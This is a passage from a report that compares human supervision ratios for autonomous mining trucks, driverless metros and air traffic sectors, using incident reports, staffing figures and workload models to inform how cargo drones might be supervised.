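Training mostly covered the manufacturer's software, and controllers learned the rest from colleagues who often had little training themselves. Experienced controllers commonly waited two or three months for the software course. Companies were reluctant to release people for training because doing so would reduce production.

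None of the four companies consistently had enough skilled controllers to cover breaks. Chirgwin takes this as a sign of high turnover and a shortage of candidates. She may be right, but the same gaps would appear if a company could hire more controllers and chose not to. Her other evidence, a 2018 poll of 80 mining specialists, concerned recruitment across the industry, not of controllers in particular.

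Many companies have moved their control rooms to cities, partly to attract more workers. Chirgwin found that most crews in the city centre where she worked still seemed short of staff, and many controllers now drove more than half an hour home after a 12-hour shift.

The journalist from Equipment World, by contrast, found Komatsu's control room rather boring to watch. But he was visiting the company's own test site in Arizona, which had no production target.

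### Counting the controllers and everyone else

Komatsu's *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* gives the most ambitious ratio. It claims that one controller per shift can supervise the entire truck fleet, while one crewed truck running day and night requires five drivers. Komatsu sells the system and doesn't state the fleet's size. The comparison also counts only the controller on duty but all the drivers employed. Under the same roster, filling the controller's position takes about five employees too.

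The other figures are more specific. The table includes two kinds of machine that still need some remote driving.

| Machine | Who gives the figure | Machines per person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks | Manager at a Komatsu subsidiary, in Equipment World | Up to 30 per "good operator" |
| Haul trucks | A working controller, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick | About 25 per controller, or 12.5 with the builder |
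| Underground loaders | Crews at the Northparkes mine, reported by Haight and Burgess-Limerick | 3 |
| Bulldozers | Accident investigation at the Wilpinjong mine, reported by Haight and Burgess-Limerick | 3 at the time of the accident |

The figure of 30 applies once staff have entered all the digging and dumping places into the system. The builder does most of that work, keeps the digital map up to date and takes some of the radio calls. Equipment World also reports that Komatsu's control centres typically have two operators, which is closer to the controller's account than to Komatsu's claim of one person per shift.

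Even at twelve or thirteen trucks per person in the control room, autonomous trucks need far fewer employees than crewed ones. At Komatsu's rate of five drivers per truck, 25 crewed trucks need 125 drivers. The same number of autonomous trucks needs one controller's seat and one builder's seat, which together take about ten employees to fill.

A controlled site does not guarantee a high ratio, because each machine may still need an operator for part of its work. Mines usually keep all other vehicles and people out of the zone where underground loaders run, so a loader's surroundings are even simpler than a haul truck's. But an operator has to fill each bucket by remote control before the loader can travel and dump by itself. Crews at Northparkes found that one person could handle four loaders but that this was too tiring, so they settled on three.

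#### Who works in the pit

A driverless fleet also needs people outside the control room. When a truck stops and cannot restart, someone has to drive out, climb into the cab and move it manually. Field builders help keep the map consistent with the ground. Drivers of light vehicles electronically lock areas where people are working, and trucks have entered such areas because someone forgot to lock them. The trucks studied at Jimblebar could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a harmless object on the road could stop a truck until somebody dealt with it.

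No mining company or regulator appears to publish the number of these workers per truck. If, for illustration, the fleet of 25 had three of them on duty, counting them would lower the ratio from 12.5 to 5 trucks per person. This calculation excludes excavator and water-cart drivers because a mine with crewed trucks needs them too.

Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies. They needed fewer drivers but more specialists in software, sensors and electrical maintenance. Driverless trucks may still save labour, because some mines may also have expanded. But the number of people in a mine's control room does not show how many people the mine employs in total.

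### Where control of the site fails

Haight and Burgess-Limerick counted 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks reported to Western Australia's mine regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group, 18 incidents, a human-driven vehicle got in a truck's way, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten others involved a loss of traction on wet roads. The regulator's database does not record how many hours the trucks worked, so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

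#### A road that existed only on the map

On a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014, the control room sent an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the other drivers about it. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that showed the truck's intended path but did not realise in time where the truck was going. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour when it detected the cart, too late to avoid a collision, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

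WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision partly to poor procedures for planning and assigning roads. The control room could have prevented the collision by confirming that the intersection was marked before releasing it for use. Watching the truck more closely would probably have helped less, because the truck was following its instructions.

Screens meant to protect human drivers can also distract them. In one near miss, a pickup driver was looking at a display mounted between the front seats and stopped about four metres from a truck. Another driver continued through an intersection and passed within ten metres of a truck that had braked for him. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that he trusted the truck to stop. If so, reliable braking may encourage people to take risks that could be fatal if a truck skids unexpectedly.

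#### Rain at Jimblebar

At about 11 p.m. on 16 March 2019, during heavy rain, an empty truck at Jimblebar lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 kilometres per hour and the empty one at 14, according to Mining Technology. Nobody was nearby. Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* reports that BHP blamed a fast-moving weather system.

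A driver can see that a road is wet, slow down and warn other drivers by radio. The driverless trucks relied on their traction controls and on people to set lower speed limits in the system. The controller depends on people in the pit to report how slippery the road is. At Jimblebar, controllers could have slowed or stopped the trucks as the rain arrived, but the public accounts do not show what warning they had.

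#### Trucks that start again

A month earlier, on 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one after the Wi-Fi failed. The truck had stopped when it lost the network, as it should have. According to press reports cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, when the connection returned, its laser sensors detected the vehicle behind it and it stayed still at first, but then reversed. Investing News Network's *FMG’s Robot Trucks Have a Fender Bender* reports that Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say there was clearly some kind of communication error between the truck and the control room.

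The controller could have had somebody check behind the truck before it moved again, although the public accounts do not establish why it reversed. The regulator, quoted in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, stressed that system operators must make sound decisions and that somebody must verify local conditions.

An incident in December 2019 came closer to killing someone. A trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down, two trucks stopped, and two workers went to recover them by hand. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not drive off, but the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because of the safety bubbles around nearby vehicles that had lost the network. When staff switched off the last of these vehicles, its bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and moved forward just as the workers were about to board.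 One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains that the trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary stop, and that workers should approach only a truck in suspended mode. The control room could have suspended both trucks before anyone went near them. A stopped truck is safe for traffic but may endanger the person who comes to recover it. During a network failure, the controller therefore needs to give careful attention to field recovery while possibly dealing with several other stopped trucks.

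#### A supervisor looking at another machine

In May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a trainee working under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one of them, another reversed into an excavator with a man inside and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The man was unhurt, but he had no other means of stopping the bulldozer, according to the NSW Resources Regulator.

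No collision-avoidance system was operating at the time, and the mine relied on a rule that crewed machines should stay out of a bulldozer's working lane. The trainee's screen showed small camera views of the bulldozer, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it understandable that someone busy with another machine did not foresee the collision. Because only a rule kept the machines apart, safety depended on continuous monitoring, and even a ratio of three to one was too high at that moment.

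### The Western Australian code

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice that courts may use as evidence of what a mine could reasonably have done. It recommends controlled entry, separation from crewed vehicles where possible, and systems that shut down safely when a part fails. A driverless operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one, even when communications fail. A company that wants to introduce driverless machines must submit a plan covering the system's limits, the control room, training and emergencies. The code does not set a supervision ratio.

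The Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote the code while the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines. The two groups held a joint workshop in 2014 to keep the documents consistent. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the existing mining standards and guidelines incomplete because they contain too little about how people and automation work together. The code has little about heavy rain beyond a suggestion to stop work in bad weather. The state's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the code was under review to reflect newer law and technology.

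The code's exclusions limit its use as a precedent for aviation. It covers the pit in detail but does not apply to remote operations centres, from which a controller may be running the pit. It also excludes uncrewed aircraft and machines on rails, such as driverless ore trains.

### The nearest match in the air

The closest equivalent in aviation would be cargo drones that fly a fixed route between two company sites, through airspace closed to other aircraft unless they have permission. The operator could survey the route, assign each drone a stretch of it, and require any helicopter allowed in to carry tracking equipment. A flight coordinator could then spend most of a shift managing traffic, as a mine controller does. But unlike a haul truck, a drone cannot simply stop where it is when the system finds a conflict, and the coordinator would still depend on accurate maps and weather reports.

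In open airspace, a drone operator lacks most of the controls that keep a mine's trucks safe. It cannot put up a barricade, train the pilots of passing light aircraft or make them watch a screen that shows where its drones are going. Some of those aircraft may not broadcast their position. Other companies' drones may cross the same area under a different control system, and no single button can stop every drone. The Wing pilots had to watch for crewed aircraft because nobody could keep them out. An operator who wants to cite a mine's 25 trucks per controller would first have to show what replaces the mine's control over who enters the site.

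## A controlled track: driverless metros and unattended freight trains

A mining company controls who enters its pit. A railway also controls where and when each vehicle can move, through its track and signalling. Metros have used this control to run trains without drivers since 1981.

Driverless metros have a much longer history than robotaxis, which carry only a few people each. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). The lines' combined length had grown by 75 percent in three years to 2,279 kilometres, or 11 percent of the world's metro network.

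Driverless metro lines can keep running through a shortage of drivers. When Paris cut metro capacity by up to half outside peak hours during the pandemic, the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept up their normal service, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, which operates such lines.

Driverless metros are the best precedent for carrying passengers without staff on board. It is less clear how many staff they still need elsewhere, or how much that staff's supervision contributes to their safety.

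### What the grades of automation measure

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. The table simplifies the international standard, which the Office of Rail and Road, the UK's rail regulator, reproduces in its guidance on unattended passenger trains, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
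| GoA0 | Sets the points | Drive on sight and handle everything else |
| GoA1 | Sets a safe route and keeps trains apart | Drive, watch the track, handle doors and emergencies |
| GoA2 | Also controls speed, acceleration and braking | Watch the track, handle doors and emergencies |
| GoA3 | Also prevents collisions with people and obstacles | Handle emergencies and often the doors |
| GoA4 | Also handles the doors and takes trains in and out of service | Nothing; the train can run without them |

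From GoA1 upwards, the signalling system keeps trains apart. This includes ordinary metros with a driver in every cab, so a company that removes the drivers does not hand this job to its control room. The new problems at GoA3 and GoA4 are watching the track, closing the doors safely and dealing with emergencies.

GoA4 describes what a train can do without anyone on board. Even at this level, the standard allows staff who supervise a line's trains, power and stations from the operations control centre to handle emergencies alongside the system or in its place. It does not set the number of staff, so two GoA4 lines may have very different supervision ratios.

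### What takes over from the driver

On the Copenhagen metro, automatic train protection prevents speeding and stops a second train from entering an occupied section of track, according to METRO Magazine. Separate software drives the trains, stops them at stations, and opens and closes the doors. A third system reports the status of every train to the control centre. As in a mine, the supervisor does not have to notice that two vehicles are about to collide.

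A driver also watches for people and objects on the track. Where there is no driver, the Office of Rail and Road expects companies to keep the track clear and to detect anything that gets onto it. Entrances to the track must alert the control centre when someone uses them. If staff have good reason to suspect that a person is on the line, trains may not continue to run unattended there. If unattended running stops for more than 24 hours, the company must check the entire line with a train before unattended trains can carry passengers again.

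The trains need sensors as well, where these are necessary for safety and reasonably practicable. A faster train takes longer to stop, so its sensors must have a longer range. Trains must also detect their own derailment, brake automatically and alert the controllers so that other trains can stop in time.

Platform doors block the easiest way for passengers to reach the track. After Paris fitted them on line 4, trespass incidents fell to zero in 2024, according to RATP Dev. *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros* (Barron, Canavan and colleagues, 2018) used data from 33 metro systems and found that the doors add 4 to 15 seconds to each stop, or 80 seconds to five minutes over 20 stops. The paper still concluded that the doors improve operations overall, largely because fewer safety incidents mean fewer delays. British guidance also accepts sensors that detect obstacles at the platform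 edge.

#### Passengers as the source of requests

On a train without staff, passengers must be able to speak directly to a controller from every carriage. If the voice link fails in any carriage, the train must report the failure as an emergency. When somebody sets off an alarm, the relevant camera picture must appear on the controller's screen immediately.

Nobody therefore has to watch the inside of every carriage. The arrangement resembles remote assistance for robotaxis, except that passengers raise many of the requests. They can report a fight, a strange smell or a sick passenger that a train's sensors might miss, whereas a cargo drone has nobody on board to do this.

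If a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, controllers normally direct the train to the next suitable stopping place, where staff and emergency services can reach it, rather than stopping it immediately. An immediate stop would avoid a collision but could leave a sick passenger in a tunnel. The Office of Rail and Road therefore considers a station the better place to wait for help, although the train can stop almost anywhere if necessary.

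People also decide when some trains may restart. After a train brakes for an obstacle, an authorised person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. Such a rule might have prevented the accident at the Christmas Creek mine, where a driverless truck reversed into a parked one after its network connection returned. The rule also creates work for someone every time an obstacle sensor gives a false alarm.

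### Dividing a line instead of its trains

Control centres usually divide work by task rather than giving each employee a set of trains. According to Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room*, Copenhagen's metro has traffic controllers, passenger information operators and control room supervisors, who together keep traffic running to plan and tell passengers and other staff what is happening. Some metros have separate desks for electric power and for train faults.

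The workload of each job grows for a different reason. A traffic controller's work depends on how many trains are running and how far they have deviated from the plan. Power work depends more on the length of the line and the equipment that feeds it. Passenger work grows with the number of stations and people, and rolling-stock work with how often trains break down. If a metro doubles the number of trains on the same track, it may need another traffic controller but no extra power controller.

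Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *The Benefits of Automation* (2020), a paper on Dublin's planned MetroLink, describes an imagined day on the line in which a passenger faints during the morning peak. An assistant in the control room speaks to the person who reported it, checks the camera, requests an ambulance and has the system hold the train at the next station, where a roving employee meets it on the platform. Meanwhile, the supervisor chooses from the computer's proposed plans for the other trains, turning one round early and adding a spare.

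For four minutes, three employees deal with one train while software runs the rest of the line. A ratio of trains to people would not describe anyone's job.

The controllers also have to cover stations, which may keep them busy even when the trains need little attention. In Copenhagen, each platform has call points with one button for emergencies and another for information, according to Intelligent Transport's *Underground operations of the Copenhagen Metro*. Controllers can see the station on camera and have direct lines to the metro's stewards, the police and the fire service.

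### Copenhagen's ratio with and without the stewards

An early METRO Magazine account of the Copenhagen system reported four to five supervisors in the control centre 24 hours a day, out of about 400 employees. Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro* lists about 30 control room employees, at least five of them on duty during the morning and afternoon peaks, plus about 90 stewards and a similar number of technical staff.

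The system's first two lines have 34 trains. If it takes five employees to fill one post day and night, an average of 18 of the 90 stewards are on duty at a time, along with an average of 18 technicians. The resulting ratios are rough, because more stewards probably work during the day than at night.

| People counted | Number on duty | Trains in the fleet per person |
|---|---|---|
| Control room at peak | 5 | 6.8 |
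| Control room and stewards | 23 | 1.5 |
| Control room, stewards and technicians | 41 | 0.8 |

Nearly seven trains per person is the figure most comparable with a robotaxi company's ratio of vehicles to remote assistants. But a company copying Copenhagen would also have to pay for stewards, who are the largest group of employees at the metro's operating company, according to Copenhagen Metro's *The operation and maintenance of the Metro is handled by Metro Service*.

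Not all the stewards can fairly be counted as replacements for drivers, because a conventional metro also needs technicians and people to check tickets and help passengers. A line with drivers would need one on duty for every train in service, plus others to cover breaks, so automation still saves labour, though less than the small number of people in the control room suggests.

The ratio also changes overnight. Copenhagen can run trains in both directions on one track, about 15 minutes apart, while staff maintain the other. Fewer trains run then, but the control room still has to cover all the stations, the power supply and the maintenance work. If four or five people stay on duty, each has fewer trains than during the day. The ratio is low at night because the control room needs a minimum number of staff, so it doesn't show the most trains they could handle.

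#### What Dublin expects to save

Transport Infrastructure Ireland expects GoA4 to reduce headcount by 35 to 45 percent compared with GoA2. The figure covers drivers, spare drivers, ticket inspectors and roving station assistants. GoA3, with one attendant on every train, would reduce headcount by 15 to 20 percent.

The saving is less than half because roving customer service staff replace many of the drivers. It also excludes control room staff, whose numbers may rise with automation. When Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014) compared costs in *Automated Metros*, they assigned extra control centre staff to the GoA4 case. The Irish figures are indicative and come from a paper written to illustrate the benefits of automation, so actual results may be less favourable.

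### Twenty minutes to reach a train

A train can usually stay safe by stopping. On Vancouver's SkyTrain, trains stopped when their onboard computers lost contact with those in the control centre, according to an independent review of two long stoppages in 2014, conducted for TransLink, the regional transport authority.

However, a stopped train is safe only while its passengers stay inside. TransLink aimed to get staff to a stalled SkyTrain within 20 minutes, before frustrated passengers could force the doors open and cause a longer delay. *Shutdown response gets C from SkyTrain troubleshooter* reports that during another stoppage a year later, about 100 employees set out for 19 stalled trains and reached 15 in time. TransLink's interim chief executive said this was not good enough.

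The 100 employees amount to about five per stalled train, although some were presumably managing crowds at stations. A supervision ratio based on the control room would not have shown that the operation needed them. TransLink responded by hiring 64 more staff. Its chief executive and the reviewer agreed that SkyTrain needed more attendants in the right places, ready to reach trains and drive them by hand.

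Dublin plans to teach all of MetroLink's operational staff, including maintenance technicians, to drive trains manually, so that whoever is on a failed train or at the nearest station can move it. Transport Infrastructure Ireland also thinks staff could evacuate a train remotely by stopping other trains, switching off the power, lowering a ramp and guiding passengers over loudspeakers while watching them on camera.

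That might work well with a calm crowd. Klemenz and Norrenbrock, both consultants at DB International, write that staff on board would not make the system itself safer but could significantly increase passengers' safety in an emergency. Someone in the carriage can help a wheelchair user or calm a panicking passenger, and a loudspeaker is a poor substitute. British guidance leaves the method open but requires a plan at least as effective as having staff on the train.

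### GoA4 trains with staff on board

Some metros put an employee on every train even though the trains can run without one. The Railway and Transport Strategy Centre (RTSC), a research group at Imperial College London, described this arrangement in a study of staffing on automated lines, presented in 2015, and called it "Attended GoA4". The employees travel among the passengers and may be there for customer service.

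A line classed as GoA4 may therefore still have staff on board, in the cab or elsewhere on the train. London's Docklands Light Railway, by contrast, runs as GoA3 in practice because attendants close the doors, but the Office of Rail and Road considers it technically capable of GoA4.

Attended GoA4 may in some cases mean that a metro does not fully trust its trains. Community of Metros' *Research*, which summarises studies for a group of metro operators, reports that some metros assign staff to trains after the testing period so that they can respond quickly if the service is unstable. But a metro may also keep attendants because passengers like to see them. Such an attendant, who might help tourists with their luggage, is not there because the train needs supervision, but may still be very useful when it breaks down.

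To compare staffing between lines, the RTSC divided the number of operational staff by the combined number of stations and trains in service. This adjusts for long lines and busy timetables. For example, a line with 20 stations, 30 trains and 100 operational staff has two employees per station or train, but more than three per train if the stations are left out.

Including the stations makes sense because a line cannot operate without them. But the measure counts a train and a station equally, although a large underground interchange may need far more staff than a train. It also does not show where the staff work, so a line with an attendant on every train could have the same score as one with all its staff on the platforms.

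A later study of 15 metros, also summarised by Community of Metros, found that unattended lines are generally more reliable than conventional ones, but that incidents on them can be harder to manage. An unattended line has no driver to deal with a fault first, so the control centre has to work out what is wrong from a distance. The greater reliability may also make incidents harder to manage, because staff who seldom see a serious fault get little practice in handling one, although the summary includes no test of this.

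### When a person has to drive

The strongest protections of a GoA4 line apply when everything runs automatically. After a breakdown, someone may have to drive a train manually while the rest of the line waits or continues under different rules.

The Office of Rail and Road permits three ways to recover a failed train after the passengers have left. An employee can board and drive it from a console, someone in the control room can drive it remotely, or another train can push or pull it. Remote driving requires a clear view of the track ahead, and a speed limit applies to both remote and on-board driving. As in any remote driving, the controller's ratio falls to one to one, in this case while the line is already disrupted.

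Rules for restarting are similarly cautious. If an accident has closed part of a line, the first driverless train through must go slowly enough to stop before hitting anything its sensors detect. If staff have been repairing the line, a train without passengers must go first. These checks take time and staff, but they avoid relying on a controller's belief that the track is clear. The mine at Jimblebar had no equivalent check when control room staff sent a truck to an intersection that nobody had marked on the ground.

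Driven and driverless trains can share a line for long periods. Paris ran both on line 4 from September 2022 to December 2023 while it completed the conversion. RATP Dev reports no major disruption but describes this phase as demanding, because controllers must manage mixed traffic under procedures that keep changing. Depots need new safety rules as driverless trains take up more space. RATP Dev sells its experience in such projects, so it has reason to stress their difficulty, but mines have had similar trouble where crewed and driverless vehicles meet.

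Line 4 is an encouraging example for mixing crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but there is a major difference in control. RATP, the company's parent, managed the conversion and ran every train on the line, with or without a driver, whereas no drone company has that control over crewed aircraft.

### Iron ore without passengers

Freight trains need no voice links, platform doors or evacuation plans. Rio Tinto moves iron ore from its mines in the north of Western Australia to the coast on driverless trains, under a system called AutoHaul. Staff supervise the trains from Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

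An ore train that breaks down may be hours from the nearest employee, but it has no passengers who might force the doors open. Rio Tinto can therefore tolerate a much longer wait than TransLink can, at least until the stationary train holds up the ones behind it. Cargo drones also carry no passengers, but they cannot tolerate a long wait once they take off, because a drone that runs out of power can hurt people on the ground.

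AutoHaul's track is more open than a metro's because roads cross it at level crossings. A loaded ore train takes so long to stop that a sensor on the locomotive may detect a stalled car too late, and a supervisor in Perth who sees the car at the same moment could not stop the train any sooner. The crossing has to provide most of the protection, with warnings for drivers and equipment that can detect an obstruction while the train is still far away. A railway can do this because it knows where every road crosses the track, whereas light aircraft and helicopters can cross a drone's route at almost any point.

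### How much of the record belongs to the track

Claims about the safety of driverless metros tend to be confident but include few numbers. Klemenz and Norrenbrock cite the many lines in operation as a sign that the industry understands and controls the risks. Transport Infrastructure Ireland blames nearly all rail accidents on human failings such as tiredness and distraction, which computers do not share. Neither compares accident rates on lines with and without drivers. Still, more than 40 years of passenger service would probably have exposed a serious flaw in the basic idea, and cities are building these lines faster than ever.

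Much of the safety of driverless metros comes from features that would protect a train with a driver just as well. Platform doors keep people off the track, and signalling already separates trains at GoA1. Many driverless lines are also new, with modern trains and stations. Fatima Arroyo-Arroyo, a transport specialist at the World Bank, makes a similar point about customer satisfaction in RATP Dev's study. She says automated lines often score highest because of a broader package that includes platform doors and reliability, rather than automation alone.

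Supervisors matter most in the few situations that the track and signalling cannot handle. They decide whether a train may pass smoke, whether someone has really left the track, and when passengers should get out. A metro with too few supervisors could have an excellent record for years and then handle one fire badly. As with the mines' safety figures, the record supports running trains without staff on board but provides little evidence about supervision ratios. To study those ratios, researchers would need to compare lines with the same equipment but different numbers of control-room staff.

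Railways also automated the separation of trains before they removed the drivers. A drone company can automate separation within its own fleet, and perhaps from other fleets that share their positions and plans with it, but not from crewed aircraft outside that system.

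## Counting workload instead of vehicles: air traffic sectors, dispatchers and remote towers

Signalling keeps metro trains apart, but people still do much of the work of separating aircraft, and aviation has long limited how much of it one person takes on. Authorities divide the sky into sectors, each a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. They estimate how busy the traffic will keep that team and use the estimate to set the acceptable number of aircraft. If too many flights are heading for one sector, managers can open another or keep some flights on the ground.

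On this view, a regulator could time a flight coordinator's tasks, decide how busy a coordinator may safely be, and let the number of drones vary with the workload, instead of borrowing a ratio from robotaxis or mines. A coordinator might be allowed to supervise more drones over open farmland than near a heliport, and a company that improved its software could show that its coordinators had less work to do.

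Controllers' time is worth measuring because it runs out before the airspace does. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, point out that a sector could hold far more aircraft if the minimum distances between them were the only limit.

### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

In the United States, the FAA gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter, the number of aircraft above which forecasting software warns staff. For more than twenty years, this number came from a simple formula. It assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time while it crosses the sector, according to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter*.

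Suppose aircraft take nine minutes to cross, on average. Nine minutes is 540 seconds, and 540 ÷ 36 = 15, so the threshold is 15 aircraft. Since 36 seconds is three-fifths of a minute, the general rule is

threshold = average minutes in the sector × 5/3

The FAA rounded the results and capped them at 18 aircraft, so a sector that took twenty minutes to cross had the same baseline as one that took eleven. Local managers could raise or lower the baseline by up to three aircraft, or by more through a separate procedure.

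Vern Payne, answering questions about the FAA's methods at an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) workshop, said the 36-second figure came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025) records his answers.

The formula is closely related to the offered load. If 15 aircraft are in the sector and each stays nine minutes, 100 pass through in an hour. At 36 seconds of work each, they need 3,600 seconds, or the whole hour. Under the formula's assumptions, a controller at the threshold therefore has no spare time. That may be acceptable for a number that triggers a warning, but it would be a bad target for a full shift.

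The threshold also depends on choices the FAA's instructions left open. Hanson and his co-authors recalculated it for sectors around Miami using 2015 traffic data. In one sector the average crossing took about ten minutes, but the average for a single hour could differ from that by four minutes, enough to shift the threshold by about seven aircraft. Excluding flights that spent less than a minute in a sector raised the threshold by one aircraft on average, and by more than three in the most affected sector.

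A more serious weakness was that the formula used 36 seconds for every sector. A sector where two streams of traffic merge takes more attention per aircraft than one where all aircraft fly level in the same direction. The formula could therefore let too many aircraft into the difficult sector and needlessly keep some out of the easy one. FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) gave this as a reason for dropping the formula, along with its failure to cover sectors that managers often combine. The agency replaced the formula with a workload model it developed with the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation. The current order, FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, has neither the old table nor the maximum of 18.

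### What happens above the threshold

A sector can exceed its threshold without anyone breaking a rule. Hanson and his co-authors call the threshold a trigger and "not a set capacity limitation". The FAA's software forecasts the traffic in each sector from flight plans, or from past traffic where an airline has not yet filed a plan. It marks a period yellow when the forecast is near the threshold and red when the forecast is above it.

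Under the current order, traffic managers are to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. For a red alert, they must tell the affected area what they expect and what they recommend. They must also log the alert, including how the sector was staffed, and keep the record for 45 days. If the same sector goes red at the same time every day, the facility has to analyse why and may have to redraw the sector.

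Managers often accept the extra traffic for a short time. Otherwise they can split the sector or add a controller. They usually slow the flow only when these steps are not enough, by spacing aircraft further apart, rerouting them or delaying departures.

A supervisor can therefore accept 17 aircraft for five minutes on a clear day, which a fixed limit of 15 would prohibit, but can also accept 17 on a bad day. The order allows managers to lower the threshold for storms, turbulence or failed equipment, but traffic managers told Hanson and his co-authors that the threshold was often not lowered in the software, even when staff knew they could handle fewer aircraft.

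### Why twice the traffic is more than twice the work

Welch and his colleagues built a model that calculates the share of a controller's time that is in use. It multiplies the time each task takes by how often the task comes up, then adds the results.

Some background work, such as checking forecasts, does not depend on traffic. Transition work comes each time an aircraft enters or leaves the sector. Recurring work, such as scanning the traffic and checking that aircraft follow their clearances, continues while an aircraft is in the sector. Conflict work arises when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The rate of conflicts grows roughly with the square of the traffic, because each additional aircraft can conflict with all the others.

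The figures below apply the model's published values to a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, with a 20-minute crossing time and 50 seconds of work per conflict.

| Type of work | Share of time with 8 aircraft | Share of time with 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 10% | 10% |
| Transition | 10% | 20% |
| Recurring | 5% | 11% |
| Conflict | 10% | 38% |
| Total | 35% | 79% |

Sixteen aircraft bring the controller close to 80 percent, the level at which controllers in earlier simulations said a sector was full. A straight-line rule based on the quiet sector would have predicted 70 percent, and the gap widens quickly as traffic grows.

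Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, later fitted a revised model to peak traffic across the United States and found a different division of work. Recurring work took the most time in sectors of average size, and conflicts did so only in very small ones. This result deserves more weight because it draws on the whole country, though both versions infer task times largely from the peak traffic that sectors handled.

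Software that keeps a company's own drones apart would remove much of the conflict work, which is the part of the workload that grows fastest. The recurring work would remain, and it resembles what Wing's pilots spent most of their time on.

### Europe's 70 percent

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, estimates sector capacity by simulation. Russo, in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, describes how a computer runs a day's flights through a model of a sector and counts a set time for each task the controller performs. At least two working controllers from the unit help check the routes, procedures and task times.

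ICAO's *The need for ATFM* includes sample times from such a simulation. A European sector commonly has an executive controller, who talks to the aircraft, and a planning controller, who arranges with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. Giving an aircraft a new instruction takes the executive 16 seconds and the planner 3. The last radio message before an aircraft leaves takes the executive 10 seconds and the planner 5.

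The sector is full when these tasks take up 70 percent of the controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. EUROCONTROL settled on that figure by comparing early simulations with exercises in which real controllers handled simulated traffic.

Russo explains that the other 18 minutes cover recovery time and work the simulation cannot break into separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Drone coordinators' main job is watching, so 30 percent of the hour might be far too little for them.

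The ICAO presentation also gives the curve for one sector, based on traffic from August 2010:

workload in percent = 0.0163 × flights² + 1.1526 × flights

The executive controller is busy about 30 percent of the time with 20 flights in the hour and 72 percent of the time with 40. Workload reaches the European threshold at 39 flights.

Other authorities use different thresholds. Payne said the FAA uses 90 percent because its systems handle much of the coordination and data entry, leaving controllers more time to separate aircraft. A participant at the workshop put the figure for Brazil and Saudi Arabia at 60 percent. On the same curve, 60 percent would allow 35 flights and 90 percent would allow 47, a third more. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each authority times a different set of tasks. Even so, measuring workload does not produce a single correct number of aircraft,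 because someone still has to decide how much workload is acceptable.

Under international rules, national authorities must assess and declare their own capacity, according to Uniting Aviation's *Advancing air traffic capacity across the Asia Pacific*. ICAO is only now writing regional guidance on how to do this because the relevant annex to its founding convention gives no detailed method, as ICAO's *Asia Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport and Airspace Capacity* explains.

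#### Flights per hour or flights at once

A sector's capacity may be an entry count (flights entering per hour) or an occupancy count (flights inside at the same time). If 40 flights enter evenly over an hour and each stays nine minutes, six are inside on average. If 20 of them enter within 15 minutes, about 12 will be inside at once, but the hourly entry count will still be 40.

An occupancy limit catches this bunching, but it may also raise an alarm over a peak that lasts one minute. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* describes a solution with two thresholds. Traffic may exceed the lower threshold a few times within a set period, but exceeding the higher one immediately counts as an overload. In a trial in late 2025, EUROCONTROL combined an entry limit with an occupancy limit to hold traffic at the level each control centre wanted (*Occupancy procedure Operational Trial 2025*, 2025).

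Drone companies need the same distinction. A cap on deliveries per hour would not stop thirty drones from taking off together at lunchtime.

### Splitting sectors and delaying departures

*ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) sets out the European order of preference, in which managers first try to fit capacity to the traffic, and fit the traffic to capacity only when they have run out of ways to adjust capacity. Planning starts at least a week ahead for events such as air shows and military exercises, and continues until the flights are in the air.

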